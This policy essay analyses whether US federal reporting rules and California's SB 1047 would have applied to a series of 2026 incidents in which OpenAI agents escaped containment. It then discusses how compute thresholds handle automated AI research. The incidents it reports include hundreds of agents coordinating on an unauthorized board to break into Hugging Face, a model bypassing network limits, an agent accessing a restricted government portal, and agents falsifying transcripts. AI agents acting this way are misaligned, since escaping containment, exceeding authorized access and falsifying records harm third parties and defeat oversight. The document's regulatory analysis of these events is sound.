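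The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face involved two models. One was a research prototype that, as OpenAI (2026) stated in an update to its first disclosure, it never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The technical report from OpenAI gives the main dates:

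- Late May: an internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: a security tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop.
- July 5: responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline. Hacking tests resume on July 7.
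- July 11 to 13: agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- July 20: OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents and tells Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date for that contact.

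On September 20, an internal research model in a training run got around OpenAI's network limits and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the event on September 25 and does not appear to have announced that it had notified any government before then. It paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the model involved.

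OpenAI also tested GPT-6.1 Astra and then withheld it from release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. It is not publicly clear when OpenAI first saw those results or whether it told any government.

In all four cases OpenAI decided what to stop and when to start again. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold on August 26. thezvi quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying it was "a good time to slow down".

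### What the quarterly notices would have told officials

OpenAI began training the prototype and several similar research models with reinforcement learning in May and June. If one of these runs was above 10^26 operations, OpenAI would have reported it to the Commerce Department on April 15 if it had planned the run by then. If it planned the run later, it would have reported it on July 15, two days after the attack ended and four days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Either notice would have listed the run but not described the agents' behavior.

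Under the federal rule, officials could have asked about that behavior afterward. If they had sent questions on August 1, OpenAI's answers would have been due on August 31, five days after it published its technical report. The first notice after the September incident would have been due on October 15, nearly three weeks after the company publicly disclosed it. Chaudhry's proposal that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week would have moved the deadline for reporting the Hugging Face attack to July 27 at the latest.

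The notices would have been more useful before anything went wrong. Officials could have learned in April that OpenAI was about to train a model it never meant to release, and asked how the company planned to contain it. But OpenAI would have described controls it believed were working. After the September incident, it said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A truthful report to the government would have contained the same assumption.

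The rule might also not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to give notice of a reinforcement learning run below 10^26 operations, no matter how much computing pre-training had used.

### Whether SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours

Each event probably involved one of the kinds of conduct in SB 1047's definition of a safety incident, such as a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. It is less clear whether each event "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, as the bill's wording seems to require, because an escape can reveal an existing danger without adding to it.

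On that reading, OpenAI probably would not have had to report the long-horizon model. The model published, without permission, a better way to train a small language model, which other researchers then used in their own entries to the same contest. This was far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million in damage. However, the incident showed that the model could find a way out of its test environment, and a cautious company might have reported it for that reason.

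SB 1047's rules on internal use would have mattered more for this model. About two months before the July post, OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. If that work went beyond training and evaluation, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to complete an assessment and put safeguards in place before starting it, and to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days.

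The Hugging Face attack is the strongest candidate for meeting the test. Hundreds of agents, acting without human direction, shared stolen credentials and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems. Many developers get models and data from Hugging Face, so an attacker with that access might have been able to tamper with what they downloaded. OpenAI could have answered that the agents had a narrow aim, since METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and that Hugging Face stopped them itself. But the question under the bill was whether the risk had increased, and the agents' narrow aim is weak reassurance because they were also acting on one another's instructions.

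Senator Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He wrote the bill and was running for Congress, so he had an interest in saying so, but the bill's text supports him. A California official said at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to KQED, the attack fell outside SB 53 because that law requires death, injury or catastrophic harm and makes an exception for safety tests. SB 1047's definition had neither limit. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

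If the 72 hours began on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after the company told the public, and would have had little benefit. The 72 hours could instead have begun on July 5, when responders found the administrator-level compromise. The report would then have been due on July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

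OpenAI could have argued that the damage on July 5 was confined to its own systems. It also says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board. But its staff had identified the board on June 27, and the bill's deadline depended on what the developer knew or had enough facts to reasonably believe. A court might well have counted what those employees knew as the company's knowledge. It is less certain that the compromise alone demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so the earlier deadline is arguable at best.

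The September run is the hardest to judge. The agent's questions were harmless, including one about the capital of France, but one of OpenAI's most capable models had an unauthorized connection to the outside world while the mechanism meant to stop it was not working. The company then paused nearly all work with its most capable models, which makes it hard to claim that the risk had not changed. Yet if courts treated every pause as an admission, companies would have a reason not to pause. The failed controls are better evidence than the pause, and they would probably have justified a report by September 23.

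GPT-6.1 Astra's bad test results would not, by themselves, have been an incident. If the model had exceeded its instructions in a sealed test without affecting anything outside it, OpenAI could have said that the test had worked. SB 1047's prohibition on unreasonable risk would have mattered more. OpenAI's decision was about release, but the prohibition also covered internal use, so the company would have had to decide whether its own engineers could safely use the model.

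California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack without the powers SB 1047 would have given him. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he later subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry. Under SB 1047, he would have received an incident report in July and could have requested the full safety protocol without a subpoena.

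### What the shutdown and protocol duties would have added

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did something close to what SB 1047 called a full shutdown. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down all work using the prototype's family of models and locked down their weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives. It then found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on July 29, nine days after it had linked the attack to its agents.

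SB 1047 required developers to prepare for a possible shutdown before they began training. A developer that had done so would have needed a reliable list of every copy of the model, and might not have found another copy at the end of July. But part of the delay may have been a choice to proceed in steps, and a duty to be able to shut a model down would not have forced the company to do it sooner.

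Business Standard reports that when the automatic stop failed in September, there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all. The shutdown conditions in an SB 1047 protocol might have settled that question in advance. But OpenAI already had a rule of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) says that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Less than a month later, the September run continued for five times that long. Either the alert did not count as one of the most severe, or staff did not follow the rule.

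SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to follow such a rule once it was in the protocol, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce it. A rule in a blog post has no such legal backing unless the company also includes it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

SB 1047 would have given the state little say over when work resumed. It required developers to set conditions for a shutdown but not for a restart, and its ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and evaluation. OpenAI could still have restarted its hacking tests on July 7 without asking anyone, although it would have had to defend that decision later as reasonable care.

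Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The outside investigators did not examine those failures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the period they could study, and METR's report states that the company's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. An auditor under SB 1047 could have examined all of this using unredacted records, but would have had to read them cautiously, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

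### The delay over the Medicare portal

On June 18, an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to the Australian government until September 10, 84 days after the access. According to TechSpot, the company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

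SB 1047 probably would not have required a report, because access to a statistics portal does not seem to have demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. If it had required one, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen no later than September 3, even if OpenAI learned of the access on the last day of August. That was a week before Australia heard. But the report would have gone to California's Attorney General, so Australia would have benefited only if he passed the news on. The federal rule had no deadline for reporting incidents.

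OpenAI was slow to disclose other minor incidents too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that by September 25 OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations, some of them public agencies, about its models' activity. Many of these events might have fallen below SB 1047's threshold individually, but together they were a warning that OpenAI's agents often ignored their limits. A rule that judges each incident separately can miss that pattern.

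### Whether either measure would have prevented the attack

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said a federal institute should regulate reinforcement learning instead. Governor Newsom's office pointed to SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats changed.

They could also argue that neither measure would have prevented any of these events. OpenAI already had isolated test environments, security monitoring, an incident response plan and the ability to stop a run. The agents got out through software flaws nobody had known about. A federal report or a California protocol would probably have described the same controls, which the agents would still have defeated.

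This is right about the federal rule, which only collected information, and probably right about SB 1047 and the first escapes in May. It is less convincing about July, because by then OpenAI had seen its agents reach the internet and had found its own software service compromised. The company was also already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these hacking tests. OpenAI later concluded that its current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Leaving the monitoring off when the tests resumed could have been a failure of reasonable care under SB 1047, and the company's lawyers would have had good reason to raise the question before July 7.

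## Whether the compute triggers would reach automated AI research

By their own measurements, AI companies now leave a good deal of AI research to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead". The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

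Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 date from a time when people did nearly all AI research. Both depend mainly on how much computing goes into training one model, but research also includes writing code, running small experiments and analyzing results, work that may not involve training a large model.

### Five activities

Suppose an American company that does business in California has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At the 2024 price estimated by Heim and Koessler, the computing cost $140 million, so SB 1047 covers the model. The company runs copies of it as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The table shows how both measures would apply to five kinds of research work, again assuming that SB 1047 became law and the Commerce Department finalized its rule.

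| Activity | Federal order and proposed rule | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations that agents manage | Yes: notice of the run | Yes: all duties before training |
| Using the finished model to write code and run experiments | No new notice, but officials could ask about it | Yes: assessment and safeguards before first use |
| A reinforcement learning run of 2 × 10^25 operations on the finished model | Probably no notice | In part: the result is a derivative |
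| 5,000 small experiments totaling 1.25 × 10^26 operations | No notice of the experiments, though a large cluster is reportable | Only through the agents that run them |
| 10^26 operations spent running agents | No notice of the agents' work, though a large cluster is reportable | Yes, whatever the number of operations |

The large training run is the easiest case. It would cost $210 million, and neither measure exempts runs that software manages. The federal rule placed its duty on a "covered U.S. person", and SB 1047 defined a developer as a "person", a term that includes companies but not programs, so the company would remain responsible for a run its agents designed and launched.

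Agents with authority to extend a promising run could still take it past 10^26 operations before the company realized the run was reportable. The federal rule would have let the company report the run afterward. Under SB 1047, the company would already have missed the deadline for its preparations, so it would have been wise to limit how much computing agents could use without a person's approval.

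SB 1047 also required senior staff to make sure that "employees and contractors" followed the safety protocol. The drafters evidently expected people to do the work, since an AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor. The company still could not have let its agents ignore the rules, because it had to implement the protocol as written.

### Building a successor

SB 1047's internal-use duties began when a developer used a model for anything not "exclusively related" to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The exemption covers training and evaluation of "the covered model", which most naturally means the same model as "a covered model" earlier in the provision.

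The exemption does not apply if the company's finished model writes training code for a successor, grades the successor's answers, or writes practice problems for it, because the finished model is then helping to train a different model. The company would have to assess the finished model and put safeguards in place before giving it any of this work.

Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million created a new covered model, so the company could not successfully argue that a successor updated on that scale was just the next version of the same model, even if it started from the same weights. The argument would be weaker still for a successor trained from scratch.

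### A model that improves itself

The exemption seems to cover a model that works only on its own improvement. A finished model might write its own practice problems, grade its own answers and adjust the settings of its own training. This work relates exclusively to training "the covered model", so the company could let it continue without completing the assessment, and the prohibition on unreasonable risk would not apply.

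The bill would have required the assessment for a model that fixes bugs in another model's code but not for one that changes itself with little supervision, even though the second is more worrying. The drafters probably had ordinary reinforcement learning in mind, where the developer cannot finish assessing a model until training has changed it.

A court would probably have rejected the literal reading that the exemption excludes a fine-tuned copy because the copy is a "derivative" and the exemption mentions only training "the covered model". Under that reading, a company could not test a derivative before meeting the duties that depend on testing.

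The exemption would often have ended sooner because of the word "exclusively", since research results are useful partly because they carry over to other models. If the model discovered a better training method and the company used it on other models, the work would no longer serve only the first model. The company's security, shutdown and protocol duties would have continued throughout the exemption, and it would have had to report any safety incident, even one during training.

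### What section 22603(a)(3)(E) added

The protocol duty was the closest either measure came to a rule on automated AI research. Section 22603(a)(3)(E) required the developer to explain how its tests dealt with the risk that the model could contribute to a critical harm by carrying out "post-training modifications" or by helping to build "another covered model".

This clause applied to a model that altered itself as well as to one that helped build a successor, because "post-training modifications" included any change to a model's capabilities. A company might have tested whether its model could remove the refusals from a copy of itself, or carry out a small training project from start to finish. It could then have set scores above which the model would lose access to the company's training systems.

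The company had to describe its testing procedure before training the model, when it could not know how well the model would do research. It could have learned something by running the tests on the previous model. If that model could already manage small training projects, a careful developer would have planned for its successor to manage larger ones.

The phrase "another covered model" limited the clause. If agents had found a way to train an equally dangerous successor with 5 × 10^25 operations, the successor would not have been a covered model, so the clause would not have required the company to test whether the agents could build it. The general duty to take reasonable care might have filled this gap, but the company could have argued that the legislature had chosen to leave such models out.

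Faster research was also not a critical harm in itself. The clause required the company to describe its tests for dangerous results but not how much of its research AI did, so the state could have read the whole protocol without learning whether that share was 5% or 80%.

### The reinforcement learning run

At the 2024 price, a fine-tuning run of 2 × 10^25 operations costs $14 million. It uses too little compute to create a new covered model under SB 1047, but it costs enough for the result to count as a derivative, even under the bill's poorly drafted definition. At that price, the definition covers fine-tuning between about 1.43 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If computing cost half as much, the same run would cost $7 million, and under the bill's literal wording its result would be neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

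Because the resulting model is a derivative, the company could not have used it if it posed an unreasonable risk, and would have had to report safety incidents involving it. The company would not have had to write a new protocol before the run or file another statement of compliance. SB 1047 also did not specify whether to add successive runs together. A company could have improved its model through five runs of this size, using 10^26 operations in all, and argued that each run was below the threshold.

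Reinforcement learning counted as training under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, but this run was well below 10^26 operations, and the rule did not clearly require the company to add the run's compute to that of earlier training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends counting fine-tuning toward the federal threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The paper bases this on a finding that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of that compute. This run used only 10%, so it would not count under this recommendation.

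A percentage rule of this kind is a poor guide to research ability. According to the same paper, fine-tuning can have a large effect on narrow tasks while barely changing general capabilities. A short run that teaches a good coding model to plan experiments could matter more for automated research than a longer run that makes it more polite.

The answer could change if the starting model were slightly smaller. A model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations costs $98 million, slightly too little for SB 1047 to cover it. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained *covered* model, so additional training of this one would not have counted as fine-tuning. A court could reasonably have treated that additional training as part of the original training. The total would then be 1.6 × 10^26 operations and $112 million, enough to make the result a new covered model.

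### Small experiments and running agents

Each of the 5,000 small experiments uses 2.5 × 10^22 operations, one four-thousandth of the threshold. Together they cost $87.5 million. Researchers use such experiments to choose the data, designs and training methods for a large run, but neither measure added together the compute used to train separate models.

SB 1047 would still have applied in this example because the company's agents are copies of a covered model. The company would have had to assess that model and add safeguards before letting it run the experiments. If people, or agents built on a smaller model, had run the same 5,000 experiments, the internal-use duties would not have applied.

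A cloud company might have noticed the experiments, because SB 1047's customer checks applied to anyone using enough computing power to train a covered model, whether or not they trained one. But the customer could truthfully have said it did not intend to train a covered model, and the cloud company would have had no duty to tell the state about the experiments. A company using its own cluster would not have faced this check.

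Running agents involves no training unless the company later uses their work as training data. It takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If the finished model has 400 billion active parameters, 10^26 operations are enough for this much work:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 1.25 × 10^14 tokens

If, for illustration, each agent processes 10 million tokens a day, that much computing could run about 34,000 agents for a year. The federal threshold did not count any of it. SB 1047's duties would have begun with the first agent, regardless of the total, although reasonable care would presumably have required stronger safeguards for 34,000 agents than for one.

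The distinction between running a model and training one becomes unclear when a company trains on its agents' work. In reinforcement learning, generating answers is part of the training process, so there is a good case for counting the computing it uses. It is harder to classify the computing behind a year of ordinary research transcripts that a company later adds to a successor's training data. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, but neither the executive order nor SB 1047 addressed the question.

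### What federal officials could have learned

The cluster report would have revealed the company's capacity for automated research. A cluster at the federal threshold, running at 40% of its peak speed, performs about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year, more than twelve times the threshold for a training run. But officials would not have known from the report whether the machines were training a large model, running thousands of experiments or answering customers' questions. The proposed rule also tied the notice to acquiring or developing a cluster, so a company would not have had to send one when it switched an existing cluster to running agents.

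*Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to report red-team results on subjects including "self-replication or propagation". Copying oneself is different from building a better successor, but the skills overlap because both may involve obtaining computing power, moving weights between machines and starting programs without permission. A company would have had to report a test in which its model copied itself to another server, but could more easily have withheld one in which the model invented a better training method.

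The list also included the use of software or tools to influence "real or virtual events". A broad reading could include a model that launches training runs. But the phrase is too vague to rely on, and the order used the list only until federal guidance on red-team tests was ready.

The Commerce Department's open-ended questions were the more promising way to reach automated AI research. Under the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the questions "must address, but may not be limited to" the listed topics. Officials could therefore have asked how much computing the agents used, whether they could start training runs and how often a person reviewed their work. One listed topic was activities related to "developing" a model, which arguably covered research toward a successor.

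The department planned to send these questions after a company had notified it of a large run or cluster. Suppose a company trained a large model and then spent three years improving it with agents, small experiments and runs of 2 × 10^25 operations. For seven quarters it would have sent short statements that it had nothing to report, and after that it would have sent nothing. The department could still have sent it a separate survey under the Defense Production Act, but officials would have needed some other reason to consider it.

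### Efficiency and the meaning of 10^26

Automated research could also make the thresholds themselves less useful. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the computing needed to match a model that once took 10^26 operations falls as follows:

after one year: 10^26 ÷ 3 = 3.3 × 10^25 operations

after two years: 10^26 ÷ 9 = 1.1 × 10^25 operations

The threefold annual drop is an assumption, but it is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. At the 2024 price of compute, the second-year run would cost about $7.8 million. The company would not have to tell the federal government about the run or prepare a protocol under SB 1047, even though the model would be as capable as the one that first crossed the threshold.

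If AI agents raised the rate to tenfold a year, the figure after two years would be 10^24 operations, which would cost about $700,000. Nobody knows whether they will. But small experiments are a natural way to find such improvements, so experiments too small to reach the thresholds could make the thresholds obsolete.

In 2024, the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become outdated. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what the thresholds were for. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They called better algorithms natural progress, as distinct from attempts to evade the law. A developer using a given method cannot use less compute without getting a worse model.

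That answers the fear of easy evasion well, but a regulator who misses a dangerous model is no better off if its developer acted innocently. Their expectation of gradual change was reasonable in 2024, but it also depends on the speed of research and is less secure if AI systems take over much of the work.

Even as training becomes more efficient, the leading companies will still reach the thresholds as long as they keep making larger models. Heim and Koessler found that the computing used for training had grown about fourfold a year. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover far more models than lawmakers intended and still miss efficient ones below it.

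The center calls the cost of covering too many models a "compliance tax". That objection applies more strongly to SB 1047's audits and protocols than to a short federal notice. A model can also be dangerous even if 200 others match it. One that can help someone make a biological weapon still has that ability when better models appear, although society may have improved its defenses by then.

### Reused models and longer answers

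A developer can also save training compute by building on an existing model. In distillation, for example, it trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that reusing a model can cut training compute by up to about tenfold, so the developer might reach the same performance with 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York's law covered distilled models until the March 2026 amendments removed them.

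Another option is to use more compute on each answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. The same paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, it reports that still larger increases can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction.

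Few companies could afford to use heavy computing on every answer for millions of customers. A developer might be willing to pay for it on a few hundred difficult research problems, because one good solution could improve all its later models. Heavy computing at the answering stage is therefore a bigger problem for a rule on internal research than for a rule on public products.

### Changing the number

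Both measures allowed updates to their compute thresholds, which defenders of such thresholds can cite in reply. But no reduction in SB 1047's compute threshold would have covered the $7.8 million run, because the bill also had a $100 million cost condition. The bill's yearly updates could also have lagged behind research, since a threshold that was right in January would be three times too high a year later.

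As *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 also covered models trained with enough computing to be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Under that test, the run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have qualified two years later without any official changing the threshold. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and two honest developers could have disagreed. The final bill used a fixed number, which was easier to apply but went out of date faster.

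Neither approach reaches most of the other research activities. Lowering the federal threshold to 10^25 operations would bring in the reinforcement learning run. Covering each small experiment would require a threshold of 2.5 × 10^22, which would also cover training runs that cost as little as $17,500. A threshold for training compute, at any level, would still exclude the operations that agents use to write code.

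### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by arguing that compute should only select models for closer examination. They compare it to an American environmental review, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carry out a fuller risk assessment only if it does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace one another.

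*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for the Trump administration's review of frontier models. Officials could keep their tests classified while publishing a compute or capability screen, so developers know whether the review applies to them. Export controls have long worked this way, with public limits such as encryption key length.

This defense works well when the filter selects too many models. A harmless model can be tested and then excused from the heavier duties. The EU's AI Act lets a developer above its threshold show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But a model that the filter misses never gets the second, better test. The AI Act addresses this by also letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold. SB 1047 had only a partial equivalent, which protected employees who reported dangerous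 models too small to be covered.

Compute is still a sensible trigger for requiring notice of a planned training run. But automated research may never produce a large model, so a government that also wants to know about that work needs a second trigger.

### Capability tests

A legislature could make duties depend on what a model can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition could cover a model that used little compute, and a test of research ability would be directly relevant to automated AI research.

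Duties that begin before a model exists cannot depend on a test of that model's capabilities. For automated research, however, officials could test the model that will do the research instead of the one it will help build. If a company's finished model can run a training project unaided, a rule could require the company to report to the government before using it to build a successor of any size.

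The tests would need careful design. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might lower its model's score on a benchmark without making the model much less dangerous. A company could also test its agents without the tools that make them good researchers. Officials would therefore need to test the whole system as the company uses it, which is slower and more intrusive than checking how much compute went into training.

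### Research spending

A rule could instead apply to companies based on their spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing which developers to cover, rather than which models, because capabilities now come from the combination of the model, the software around it and computing power. This approach suits automated research, where a company may improve all three without one large training run.

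*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the August blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a developer that has trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The example company meets the compute condition. If in the following year it did only the small experiments and the reinforcement learning run, it would spend $101.5 million and just meet the spending condition.

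The company's spending on agents would not count, because running them is not training. A company that cut its experiments to $80 million and spent $500 million on agents could fall outside the rule while automating more of its research. The first condition would also exclude a new company that reached the same capabilities with less than 10^26 operations, at least until the regulator changed the threshold.

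A better trigger would count all the computing a company uses for AI research in a year, including experiments and agents. In the example, the total would be 2.45 × 10^26 operations even without the large training run, so a yearly threshold of 10^26 would cover the company. Cloud bills and cluster records could support the count. The company would need some accounting to separate research from serving customers on the same machines, but it would not have to judge what its models might do. This measure would still miss an unusually efficient small laboratory, so it would work best alongside a capability test.

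### The share of research that AI does

The most direct measure is how much of the research people have handed over to AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint uses this measure for disclosure, not to decide which companies are covered. Each quarter, developers would report the share of their computing devoted to autonomous work in several categories of research, and how many of the outputs people had checked. If automation changed materially between reports, they would have four business days to tell the government.

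The group treats companies' estimates of the hours of human work AI has replaced only as a supplement, because computing is easier to audit. This is sensible because an index like Anthropic's depends on deciding who "led" a project, and two companies could describe the same collaboration differently. Anthropic reported a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, and a change that fast also supports prompt notice between quarters.

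A share of computing can mislead too. Suppose agents use 5 × 10^25 of a company's 2 × 10^26 research operations in one quarter, or 25%. The next quarter, the company adds a human-managed training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The agents use as many operations as before, but their share falls to 10%. Reporting each category separately would reduce this problem, and reporting the number of operations as well as the share would remove it.

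A trigger based on the share of research done by AI would select the wrong companies. A two-person start-up might leave 90% of its research to AI without being able to build anything dangerous, while a large developer at 20% could be running tens of thousands of agents. A company could also lower its share on paper by having an employee approve each result without reading it. The blueprint addresses this with two conditions: reviewers must receive work slowly enough to assess it, and they must be able to intervene before other systems use it. An examiner could check both in the company's records, for example by comparing the number of changes an employee approved in a day with the time it takes to read one.
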